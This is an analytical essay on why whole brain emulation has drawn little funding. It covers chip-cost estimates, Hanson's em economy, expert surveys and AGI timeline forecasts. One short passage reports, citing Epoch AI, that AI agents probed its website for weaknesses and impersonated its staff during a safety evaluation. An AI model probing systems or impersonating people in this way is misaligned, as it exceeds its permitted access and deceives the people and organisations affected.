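| Swiss state | Blue Brain | 2005–2024 | CHF 330 million, by Markram's figure | A method for building digital brains |
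| DARPA | SyNAPSE, including IBM's cat-sized model | 2009 (model announced) | No separate figure for the simulation | Low-power, brain-like electronics |
| European Union | Human Brain Project | 2013–2023 | €406 million, out of €607 million from all sources | Stronger industry, better medicine, new computers |
| Inait's investors | Inait | From 2018 | $65 million, by Markram's figure | AI products |
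| Eon's investors | Eon Systems | Undated first round | $3.5 million | A mouse emulation, then human ones |
| Mark and Mary Stevens, Clara Wu Tsai | Stanford Digital Brain Project | Announced 2026 | Undisclosed | A "digital twin" of the human brain |

The funders' aims affected what the projects produced. DARPA wanted chips and got them. The Swiss government, as Markram tells it, gave him "the mandate to go find the recipe to build the brain", and Blue Brain produced a recipe rather than a brain. Because the EU had several aims, the Human Brain Project could drop the simulated human brain and still meet its written goal.

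Eon's backers made a much smaller and riskier investment. Untapped Ventures, which joined the round led by Protocol Labs, hopes emulation will help to treat brain diseases, provide blueprints for AI and explain consciousness. It argues that AI can now check connectomes at a thousandth of the former cost. But in its announcement, Untapped writes as if the whole mouse brain had already been mapped, when researchers have mapped only small pieces in the detail a connectome needs. It also says that only the worm has a complete connectome, although Philip Shiu's fruit fly model was based on another. The $3.5 million could pay for a demonstration that attracts more investors, but it is only about a third of 1% of the $1 billion that Schons estimates a mouse emulation would cost.

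In the newest philanthropic project, Stanford plans to scan about 100 people for a total of 14,000 hours over five years and train an AI model on the results instead of simulating neurons, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The scans use functional MRI and magnetoencephalography, which picks up the magnetic fields of active neurons. With about 140 hours from each person, the model might predict brain signals very well. But neither method shows individual neurons or synapses, so the result would be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's narrow sense, not an emulation.

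### Compared with spending on AI

The known sums in the table total roughly $1 billion over about 20 years. The largest AI companies each spend many times that in a year. Figure AI raised $675 million in one round, about two-thirds of the table's total.

The comparison is rough. AI companies spend heavily on serving customers as well as on research. The table leaves out IBM's own money and the Chinese, Japanese and American funders of the largest recent simulations, while much of the European money went into atlases and software. Even if the true total for brain simulation were ten times higher, the gap would still be very large. There is also a wide gap in the number of people working in each field. Zanichelli and colleagues count fewer than 500 people working directly on emulation, and think the number stays below 5,000 even with overlapping work in neuroscience, hardware and software.

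Money on this scale shows that a lack of capital is not what holds emulation back. The largest AI companies could afford the tens of billions of dollars that Schons optimistically estimates for a human emulation. But an AI developer can sell each model while working on the next and use the revenue to raise more, while someone who has scanned half a brain has nothing comparable to sell. Investors do fund other neuroscience. *Investors bet on transformative BCI tech for neuro disorders* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they have put an estimated $2 billion in two years into brain–computer interfaces, devices that link the brain to a machine. These could treat patients long before anyone understands the whole brain.

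It is harder to tell from the gap whether emulation would work. Investors may think it will fail, but a long wait could put them off even if they were sure of success. Schons's optimistic schedule puts a human emulation about 22 years away, and few companies plan that far ahead. An investor who wants a 15% annual return needs $1.52 back for each dollar after three years, and about $21.60 after 22 years.

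Brain mapping may also be neglected, because a connectome is most useful if everyone can study it, so whoever pays for one captures only part of the benefit. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that university laboratories are poorly suited to such large engineering projects, and want reliable long-term funding for start-ups and for non-profit teams set up to solve a single technical problem. They have a stake in this funding, since they work in the field, and one of the five, Shiu, later joined Eon. But the cost of tracing a neuron has fallen more than a hundredfold on fairly modest budgets, which suggests that more money would speed up mapping.

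Neglect explains less about the attempt to simulate a whole human brain. The neuroscientists who protested against the Human Brain Project in 2014 knew the field far better than most investors do, so their doubts are stronger evidence of poor near-term prospects than the small sums companies have raised.

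## The argument that markets favour purpose-built AI over simulated minds

Brain emulation has attracted little private money, and one explanation is that hardly anyone would buy the product. Even if engineers could copy a human mind, employers could get the same work done more cheaply by AI designed to do it. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. Buyers of intellectual work pay for finished tasks and don't care what kind of mind does them.
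2. AI trained for a task does it more cheaply than a copy of a human brain.
3. A copied person brings costs that no buyer wants, such as moods, fatigue, possible rights and legal risk.
4. A company that learns something useful on the way to an emulation earns more by putting it into ordinary AI than by finishing the emulation.
5. Money therefore goes to other kinds of AI, and emulation comes late or never.

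Belkin (2026), in *Lena, or the road not taken*, argues that there is "unlikely to ever be economic demand" for simulated human brains. The title refers to a 2021 story by Sam Hughes about Miguel Acevedo, the first person whose brain scan becomes a file that anyone can run. In the story, companies use digitised brains to drive vehicles, write reports and translate. Belkin points out that today's AI already matches or beats the fictional uploads at many of these jobs. Belkin adds that simulated brains carry "legacy code" from evolution, which did not select for modern office work. In Belkin's view, using one to write software makes no more sense than using a human brain to do long division.

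Horses did not evolve to pull carriages, but people relied on them until engines became cheap and reliable. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, made a similar point about carrier pigeons, which carried messages for millennia before planes. A simulated mind that is poorly suited to its work can still sell well until something better is available at a lower price, so the argument that markets favour purpose-built AI depends mostly on costs.

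### The price of an hour of thought

The most detailed estimate comes from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay that the aggregator PulseAugur credits to djbinder, a username on the forum LessWrong. The author used the AI model Claude extensively for the calculations and the writing. Claude largely wrote the appendices, which contain most of the work on computing costs, so the figures deserve some caution. The main sum is easy to check. An emulation needs about 20,000 chips of the H100 class, mainly to hold its synapses in memory, and each chip rents for about $2 an hour:

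20,000 chips × $2 = $40,000 an hour

The emulation could run somewhat faster than a person. The program advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and all the chips have to finish one step before any can start the next. Each chip takes about 11 microseconds to update its roughly 4.3 million neurons. A step can last 100 microseconds at human speed and 20 microseconds at five times human speed, which leaves some time for the chips to exchange spikes. At ten times human speed, a step can last only 10 microseconds, which is less than the update takes. An hour of thought therefore costs between $8,000 at five times human speed and $40,000 at human speed. The essay puts a skilled worker at about $200 an hour, so the emulation is 40 to 200 times as expensive.

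Other reasonable assumptions change the result, but not enough to make the emulation competitive. The essay gives a range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips. With 10,000, each chip would have to update twice as many neurons, so the top speed would drop to about four times human speed. Rents have also risen above $2 an hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for transactions in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised prices.

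| Chips | Rent per chip-hour | Speed (human = 1) | Cost per hour of thought | Compared with a $200 worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $2.00 | 4 | $5,000 | 25 times |
| 20,000 | $2.00 | 5 | $8,000 | 40 times |
| 20,000 | $2.00 | 1 | $40,000 | 200 times |
| 20,000 | $2.74 | 1 | $54,800 | 274 times |
| 40,000 | $3.53 | 1 | $141,200 | 706 times |

Newer chips would not help much at current prices. Nvidia's B300 has 3.6 times the memory of an H100, so about 5,600 of them could hold the same synapses. But EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B300's rent at $10.85 an hour in late November, so renting them all would cost about $60,000 an hour.

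Emulation compares even less favourably with other AI. By the essay's figures, a leading language model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an emulation would need several hours at $40,000 an hour, roughly a million times as much. This exaggerates the gap because it leaves out the model's intermediate reasoning, its failed attempts and the time a person spends checking. A fairer test is whether the emulation would be worth more than all the copies of a leading model that the same 20,000 chips could run. That is 1,250 to 2,500 copies at 8 to 16 chips each, or 200 copies if future models need 100 chips each.

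Today's AI still can't do everything a good employee can. According to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI tested six models in November 2026 on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. A faithful emulation of one of those employees could presumably meet it, but so could the employee, for a small fraction of the price. An emulated worker would have to compete with AI on the tasks AI can do and with living people on the rest.

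The brain itself is energy-efficient, running on about 20 watts, while 20,000 H100s can draw around 14 megawatts. Simulating it is expensive because its cells and synapses must be reproduced on chips built for a different type of calculation.

### Why cheaper AI does not mean cheaper emulations

In the Epoch AI article *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well at 0.04 cents a question.

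Emulations would miss out on most of this fall in price. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a slower but still rapid fall of five- to tenfold a year, and attributes it to competition between sellers, better hardware and better algorithms. A language model's developer can replace it with a smaller network that scores the same, and customers will be happy with the change. An emulation's developer has much less freedom, because a program that drops most of the neurons and synapses is no longer an emulation. The estimate of 20,000 chips already assumes some software savings, including deleting weak synapses.

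The remaining factor is hardware. Roodman and Bye report that the price of AI performance has fallen six times as fast as the price of computing. If this compares compound rates, computing gets about 1.5 times cheaper each year (13 to the power of one sixth). At that pace, an emulation would need roughly nine to twelve years to become 40 to 200 times cheaper and match the skilled worker on cost. It would take longer if memory, the main constraint, improved more slowly than processors, as it has in the past.

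Other AI would also keep getting cheaper in the meantime. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a given level of performance falls more slowly over time, but is still dropping 4.7-fold a year even two years after AI first reaches that level. The price gap with emulation would therefore keep widening about threefold a year.

Benchmark prices are an imperfect guide to what customers pay. One reader of the article commented that the cost of retries, checking and human approval probably falls much more slowly than the cost of an answer. Another noted that AI companies sell at a loss, so part of the drop may be a subsidy from investors. Both are reasons to doubt the exact figure of 13, but neither is a reason to think emulations would share in the software savings.

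Computing may even become more expensive. Jack Clark reports the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that smarter AI will push up the price of chips, because each chip can then do more valuable work. If one H100 could do the work of a $200-an-hour professional, a company might pay nearly $200 an hour to rent it, and 20,000 of them would cost almost $4 million an hour. Rents probably would not stay that high, because the many new digital workers would drive down the price of their work and manufacturers would build more chips. But anyone running an emulation would have to outbid companies that could use the same chips more profitably.

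### Employing a simulated person

An emulation's human weaknesses are a smaller problem than they first appear, because an operator could save a copy of a well-rested, cheerful worker and restart from that copy whenever the worker became tired or irritable. The worker would then lose everything it had learned since the save, which would be acceptable for answering routine questions but not for managing a long project.

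Some people would go further and edit the mind. In the discussion on Overcoming Bias, one commenter suggested replacing desires such as love and hate with a simulated reward for finished work. Another objected that the mechanism attaching people to a spouse may also attach them to their colleagues and firm, and that most jobs require social skills. Nobody knows enough about the brain to settle this. An employer who could redesign a mind that thoroughly would have little reason to keep the rest of it human.

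Rights could be cheap or ruinously expensive, depending on what they included. Paying an emulation $200 an hour would add only 0.5% to 2.5% to the cost of running it. A legal right not to be switched off would mean renting the chips all year:

$40,000 × 8,760 hours ≈ $350 million a year

An emulation could also sue, strike or leave, and a ban on making copies would remove much of its commercial appeal. Companies would not face these problems for many years, but the prospect could discourage investors now. If cheaper computing ever cut the cost of running an emulation to a dollar an hour, wages and legal duties would be the main expense, and employers would have a strong reason to prefer AI that nobody regards as a person.

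Purpose-built AI can also cause trouble. Epoch AI reports that AI agents probed its website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff in October 2026, during another organisation's safety evaluation. Buyers of purpose-built AI don't have to pay it wages, but they still have to pay for supervision.

### What half an emulation is worth

Researchers on an emulation project would learn a lot about the brain before they produced a working mind, and they might be able to sell some of that knowledge. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems would mainly help ordinary AI, because extracting some of the brain's capabilities is much easier than copying a whole mind. This gives investors a reason to stop before the emulation is complete.

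The history of AI suggests that such discoveries are fairly rare. An appendix to djbinder's essay sorts 20 major advances in machine learning by how much neuroscience influenced them. Neuroscience strongly influenced two, the neural network itself and the convolutional networks long used to recognise images. Five have a weak connection to it, and the other 13 have none, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the essay, djbinder estimates that neuroscience will contribute about 3% of future progress in AI, and considers zero the most likely figure. The classification is debatable, and a list of past successes can't rule out one very valuable discovery. To allow for this, djbinder guesses that there is a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that would speed AI up by five years.

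The market argument holds even if neuroscience contributes so little that a half-finished emulation is not worth much to an AI company, because the argument only compares two ways of using a finding. Trying the finding in an existing AI system might take a small team a few months, while finishing a human emulation would cost tens of billions of dollars by Schons's optimistic estimate. IBM made a similar choice when its cortex project led to a chip for conventional neural networks.

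### Hanson's case for copying people

Robin Hanson, the best-known defender of the opposite view, starts from the idea that human-level AI may be extremely hard to design. In that case, computers could become powerful enough to run a mind long before anyone knew how to write one. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) compares uploading to moving a program to a new type of computer, which a programmer who knows the language can do without understanding how the program works.

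In his account, uploads are so valuable because they can be copied. He imagines that someone offers to pay for a copy of an uploaded contract lawyer, who agrees if the copy would find its life worth living. The copy needs no childhood, schooling or legal training and can start earning at once, so a lender might finance its computer and take repayment from its wages. The lawyer can repeat this as long as lawyers' wages cover the loan and the lowest standard of living she would accept for a copy.

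Suppose lawyers earn $150,000 a year, a computer costs $20,000 a year in loan payments, and the uploaded lawyer would accept $30,000 to live on. Every new copy makes money until competition pushes the wage down to $50,000. By then, most other lawyers have lost their jobs or taken a large pay cut, and a large share of working lawyers are copies of one woman. Only a few uploads have to think like her for this to happen, as long as they don't collude to keep wages up and nobody stops them.

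Hanson extends the reasoning to the rest of the economy. If no upload had the right training, investors could pay for one to learn the trade and then recover the cost from thousands of copies, much as software companies do. They would look for capable people who value life even when it is hard, so the workforce would soon be mostly people who don't mind long hours and low pay. This is a good answer to the worry about moods and motivation, because investors would select suitable minds instead of redesigning them. Total wealth would rise even as wages fell, and people who owned shares in the new economy could stop working and still get richer.

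He also thought voters might ban uploads or restrict copying, though he expected other countries to develop them anyway. He advised governments to tax uploads and compensate people who lost out. Thieves, he warned, might steal a single copy and torture millions of duplicates into working as slaves. He thought it unwise to treat uploads as property, and recommended letting them live and trade under the same institutions as everyone else.

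Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) develops this into a full description of a society of "ems", his word for brain emulations. The plan is to train one em for a job and "copy it a million times". Once ems were cheap, perhaps within a century, they would displace humans in most jobs, and the world economy might double every few weeks.

The economics is largely sound if two conditions hold. One is that emulation arrives well before other human-level AI. Hanson wrote in 1994 that the upload era would end once such AI became available at a competitive cost, so he and Belkin disagree less about what buyers want than about which technology is harder. In a talk on his book, Hanson said that AI researchers with at least 20 years in the field typically told him it had moved 5 to 10% of the way to human-level ability in that time, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, going the whole way would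 take two to four centuries.

That projection has not held up well. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI. Exam performance is not the same as the ability to do a job, but the slow, steady progress that Hanson's colleagues described has ended.

The other condition is that running a copy costs less than the copy can earn. In 1994 Hanson assumed that an upload would need 10^15 bits of fast memory, or 125 terabytes. That would fill about 1,560 H100s and cost over $3,000 an hour. By djbinder's higher estimate of 20,000 H100s per emulation, all the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 (about 40 million H100-equivalents, according to the essay) could run only 2,000 emulations. A million copies would need 500 times as many chips. Hanson was counting on far better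 computers, so these figures do not refute him, but they suggest that by the time anyone could afford a million copies of a lawyer, other AI would already have been able to use the same cheap hardware.

One of Hanson's readers offered to bet that the salaries of uploads would always stay below 10% of GDP. Hanson had proposed that the betting period start only when renting an upload cost about as much as a typical human wage, and that the bet be settled within ten doublings of the economy. On those terms, the bet would stay open forever if uploads never became that cheap.

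### Making the copy smaller

Developers might reduce the cost by compressing the emulation. They would run the full version and train a much smaller artificial network to imitate it, a process called distillation. Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for matching the brain's abilities corresponds to about 15 H100s, or $30 an hour at $2 an hour each. A distilled emulation that ran at that price would easily undercut a worker who costs $200 an hour.

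Nobody knows whether this would work. The essay's author expects that developers could distil the next few seconds of a person's behaviour fairly cheaply, but is much less confident that they could distil how the person's beliefs and memories change over years. If developers could train the small network on the spikes of each brain region separately, every second would supply a lot of data. If they could use only what the person said and did, they would have to run the full emulation for far longer. At five times human speed, each year of the emulated person's life would cost about $70 million to record. That person might also have to live through years of experience only to produce training data.

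A good distillation would weaken the price objection but strengthen the claim that partial results end up in ordinary AI. A commenter on Overcoming Bias argued that anyone who knows which shortcuts preserve a mind's abilities must understand a good deal about how it works, and could use that knowledge to design AI directly. Distillation might not require that understanding, since the training process finds the shortcuts. Even so, the product would be an artificial network trained on brain data, and it would compete with networks trained on text and practice. It would sell if the brain data gave it an ability the others lacked, such as learning a new job from a few examples.

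### Customers who want a person

The clearest exception to the market argument is buyers who are not paying for tasks. Someone who hopes to survive death as an upload, or to keep a particular relative or colleague, has no use for a cheaper AI that does the same work. Price also matters less to these customers because they can wait, and a stored brain scan needs no H100s until someone runs it. Hanson thought many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, people whose bodies or brains are kept frozen after death in the hope of revival. If computing kept getting 1.5 times cheaper each year, the cost of running an emulation for a year would fall from $350 million to $100,000 in about 19 years.

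People who want to survive as uploads would also be the hardest customers to satisfy. An employer might accept a generic human mind, but these customers would need their own memories and personality, with update rules accurate enough to preserve them for decades. Demand for survival could help pay for brain preservation and scanning long before anyone sold an upload, but it would not by itself create an economy of simulated workers.

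People worried about dangerous AI are another possible source of demand, since they might want copies of trusted humans to supervise it or to study as examples of human values. Concern about AI drew Schons to the field, though he has become less certain that emulation would help because AI is developing so fast. The essay is more sceptical, arguing that living people with AI tools could do the supervising for far less, and that even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person might not remain trustworthy in such strange circumstances.

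### Emulation as a hedge

Koene (2024), in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, published by the Carboncopies Foundation, gives investors a different reason to fund emulation. He starts from an argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that AI is using up a set of one-time gains. Developers can raise spending on a model from millions of dollars to hundreds of billions, but hardly any further. They can switch to specialised chips only once, and they will find the easiest improvements to algorithms first. If these gains do not produce AGI by the early 2030s, progress could become very slow.

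Koene reasons that developers would then need new ideas, which might have to come from the brain. He wants researchers to study whole brains because he suspects that human intelligence depends on several algorithms working together. For example, the hippocampus and its neighbours can store an event after a single experience, while the visual cortex builds complex features from simple ones. Studying either alone would not show how they cooperate. He also wants models of real circuits from individual brains, so that researchers could follow one thought from beginning to end and test what caused it.

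A hedge can be worth funding even if it is unlikely to prove useful, and Koene's would cost little by the standards of the AI industry. But AI has kept improving quickly since he wrote, so the situation he wanted to insure against now looks less likely. His plan would also produce insights to build into other AI rather than simulated people to hire. His argument is a good reason to fund brain mapping, and it is consistent with the view that buyers will prefer purpose-built AI.

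### Narrow AI has not won

Discussions of this subject often conflate the claim that companies will avoid simulated minds with the claim that they will prefer narrow systems, each built for a single task. The first claim has held so far, but it has been tested only weakly because no one has ever had a simulated mind to sell. Investors have only declined to fund attempts to make one.

The second claim has failed. The largest sums now go to general-purpose models that write, program, translate and analyse data. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion.

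A language model is purpose-built but can do thousands of different tasks. Part of the confusion comes from the word "purpose-built", which sounds like "narrow". This range is useful to buyers because most jobs mix many kinds of work, and a company that uses one model for all of them does not have to buy, connect and maintain dozens of separate programs. The developer can also spread the cost of training over millions of customers.

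Specialisation still matters. Stanford HAI reports that by March 2026 the best models from four companies were almost level in a ranking based on users' votes, which moved competition towards cost, reliability and performance in particular fields. But a company that wants an AI lawyer can adapt a general model instead of building one from scratch. People who expected markets to fund only narrow tools, and so never to pursue AGI, were wrong about what customers wanted.

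Hanson was right that a mind becomes far more valuable when its owner can train it once and run many copies. Language models already work this way. A developer spends an enormous sum to train one, runs it on thousands of machines at once, and charges more than the running cost to recover the investment, as Hanson expected investors in uploads to do. Each copy needs far fewer chips than an emulation would, and developers don't have to scan a brain to make the model.

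## Forecasts: whether emulation or other AI comes first

Hanson's economy of copied workers could come about only if emulation arrived well before other human-level AI. Most forecasters now expect the opposite order. Typical forecast dates for a human emulation run from the late 2040s to the end of the century, while many recent dates for AGI fall in the 2030s or earlier. Both involve a lot of guesswork, especially the emulation dates.

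### The last part to arrive

The usual way to forecast emulation is to split it into parts, estimate when each will be ready, and take the latest date. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, did this with a program that picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, works out when emulation would arrive, and repeats the process 100,000 times. Each run produces three dates:

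- For computing, the program picks a level of detail for the brain model and a budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It then projects past trends to find when that budget will buy a fast enough machine.
- For scanning, it assumes that serious research starts at some point in the next 30 years and takes about ten more years to succeed, much like the project to map the human genome.
- For turning a scan into a working model, it uses the same starting date but a much wider spread, because nobody knows how hard the problem is.

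The date of emulation is then

T(emulation) = max(T(computing), T(scanning), T(interpretation))

If scanning works by 2041, scientists can interpret the scans by 2050 and the computer becomes affordable in 2066, emulation arrives in 2066. Because emulation needs all three parts, its overall forecast is later than the forecasts for the parts. If each part independently had an even chance of being ready by 2060, the chance that all three would be ready by then would be one in eight.

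Half of the successful runs reach emulation by 2064. Some later papers credit this date to the 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom, but it comes from version 1.2 of Sandberg's 2014 paper. The earlier versions gave 2059, which is the figure Hanson quoted in *Computing Cost Floor Soon*. The median moved by five years because Sandberg switched to a different set of historical data on computing. He also tried a different type of curve:

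| Assumed trend in computing | Median | Middle half of dates | Runs that never succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off, older data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% |
| Levels off, newer data | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% |
| Grows exponentially forever | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None |

Hanson objected mainly to the levelling off, because he found it very implausible that computers would soon stop getting cheaper forever while still costing far more than brains. But Sandberg's exponential curve gives a much later date, because it follows the slow growth of the whole historical record and misses the faster growth after 2000. The choice of data and curve alone moves the median by 56 years. Sandberg himself advised treating the results very cautiously, since they mostly combine his own guesses.

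Computing was the last part to arrive in 56% of Sandberg's main runs, interpretation in 35% and scanning in 8%. That order now looks wrong, because AI companies have built clusters big enough for a fairly simple emulation and spend far more than his maximum of $1 billion. He also expected storage to be sufficient many years before processing speed, but memory now determines how many chips an emulation needs.

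If computing isn't a constraint, emulation should arrive sooner, but the forecast then depends on interpretation, the part Sandberg thought hardest to estimate. He pointed out that researchers can't compare it with similar projects until they know what kind of problem it is, which is too late for the comparison to be useful. Slow progress in computing would give some warning, because small animals would be emulated first, but a breakthrough in interpretation could come suddenly after decades of little apparent progress.

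The year 2064 is therefore still a reasonable guess, because it falls within Schons's range of dates and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes the goal as "likely a few decades away". However, no one has confirmed the model behind the 2064 date.

### What experts expected in 2025

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about computers that have subjective experiences. They included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other four claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad counted a system as a digital mind only if it could be benefited or harmed about as much as a typical human.

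They asked how likely it was that each type of system could have experiences in principle, and which type would be the first digital mind. The median answers were:

| | Could have experiences | Will be first |
|---|---|---|
| Brain simulation | 88% | 15% |
| Machine learning | 70% | 50% |
| Other, such as neuromorphic or quantum computers | 85% | 10% |
| No digital mind is ever created | – | 20% |

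Respondents thought a brain simulation was the most likely to be conscious but did not expect it to come first. Their reasons included the difficulty of scanning, the much larger investment in machine learning and the record of past brain projects. One said the Human Brain Project had failed to meet its ambitious goals. Another thought emulations would come first only if machine learning stalled.

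The 15% is a forecast about consciousness, not about whether emulation will reach human-level ability before other AI. A respondent who thinks language models will never be conscious could give brain simulation a high number and still expect AGI next year. Most respondents expected AGI to come before any digital mind, and the median chance they gave to a digital mind coming first was 27.5%. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously.

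Forecasters now expect AGI much sooner than they did a few years ago. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than in a similar 2022 survey. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though the site uses a definition that is easier to meet.

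These forecasts have problems too. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave a median date of 2116 when asked about the full automation of labour instead. Sarma and colleagues also cite limited evidence that people tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. But that tendency can't explain why the Metaculus date moved 37 years closer in about six years.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

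METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons on a set of mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in autumn 2028.

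The speed of the trend is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the differences between individual people, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

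Some doublings are also harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Forecasters have still tended to guess too low. In January 2026, Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already seemed much too conservative.

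A long time horizon is good evidence that a model can carry out extended technical work with a clear goal, but weaker evidence that it can choose the goal. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

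Ordinary work is also messier than a benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam, who criticised Guillen's computing estimate for CCortex in 2003, compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with AI companies' internal figures. For the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a strong reason not to read 27 hours as "three days of any employee's work". But the internal results are improving too. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, double the share in March.

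The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), comes closer to ordinary jobs. It measures how often AI agents complete whole freelance projects, which real customers had paid for, at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. That is a large gain in about a year, but Fable still failed on most of the projects. Freelance projects also come with a brief and an end point, whereas an employee has to learn a job over months, work with colleagues and notice what needs doing without being asked.

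OpenAI's target for AI research is more ambitious. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company said it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and wanted an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is an aim rather than a forecast, and OpenAI has an interest in sounding confident. Reaching the target would not by itself amount to AGI, since an AI that could do AI research might be poor at other jobs, but it could bring AGI much closer by speeding up the remaining work.

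Some of this acceleration may have begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the increase (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

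Based on this estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI better than the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave a chance below 4% of this much acceleration by November. Forecasts that change this quickly deserve some caution. But even if AGI arrives 20 years later than they predict, it will still come well before Sandberg's median date for emulation.

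### Emulation as a latest date for AGI

Some people argue that emulation sets a deadline for AGI, because engineers can still copy a brain if every other approach fails. An emulation that can do a capable person's work is an AGI, so AGI cannot arrive later than the first such emulation. But this gives a calendar date only if someone knows when that emulation will arrive.

Sandberg's median of 2064 applies only to runs in which emulation succeeds. Including the 20% that never do gives

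chance of emulation by 2064 = 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

chance of emulation by 2080 = 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%

Even these figures assume that a computer can reproduce what matters in a brain and that a scan can capture it. Sandberg left both doubts out of the model because he saw no way to quantify them, and he warned against treating the 20% as a serious estimate. With his older data on computing, the chance of emulation by 2059 would be less than 25%.

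To meet the deadline, researchers would also have to find the brain's update rules, funding would have to continue, and the work would have to avoid being stopped by a ban or catastrophe. Funding might be easier to find if other AI had stalled, because developers would have huge numbers of chips and a reason to try something else. The human brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible, which is a reason to expect AGI eventually but not by any particular year.

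### What the failed projects imply

When a brain emulation project falls far short of its goal, that is fair evidence that emulation is hard. Markram's missed dates are a good reason to distrust short schedules for emulating a human brain, and Caviola and Saad's respondents used the record this way. Applying the same reasoning to AGI requires assuming that AGI must come from copying brains, or at least needs the knowledge these projects lacked.

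Brain simulation projects mainly lacked biological data, which developers of language models did not need. Language models learned from text and practice, and they improved rapidly while brain simulations grew larger without learning to do anything. The simulation projects' failures would matter much more if today's AI turned out to lack an essential ability that only neuroscience could supply. One such ability might be learning a job over several years, which tests based on time horizons or freelance projects do not measure well. Even then, AI developers might find their own way to do it.

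OpenAI's date of March 2028 deserves some of the suspicion that Markram's dates deserved, because both come from people raising money for the work. But outsiders can follow AI's progress every few months through its results on tests and paid projects, while Blue Brain never had a comparable test of how close it was to a working brain.

### Spillover from brain research

A project that fails to emulate a brain could still help someone else build AGI. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) pointed out that emulation and AI based loosely on the brain can draw on the same neuroscience research. Eth wanted emulation to come first because uploads of careful, ethical people might then design other AI more safely. He acknowledged that pursuing emulation might instead produce brain-like AI, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered more dangerous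 than either emulation or AI designed from scratch.

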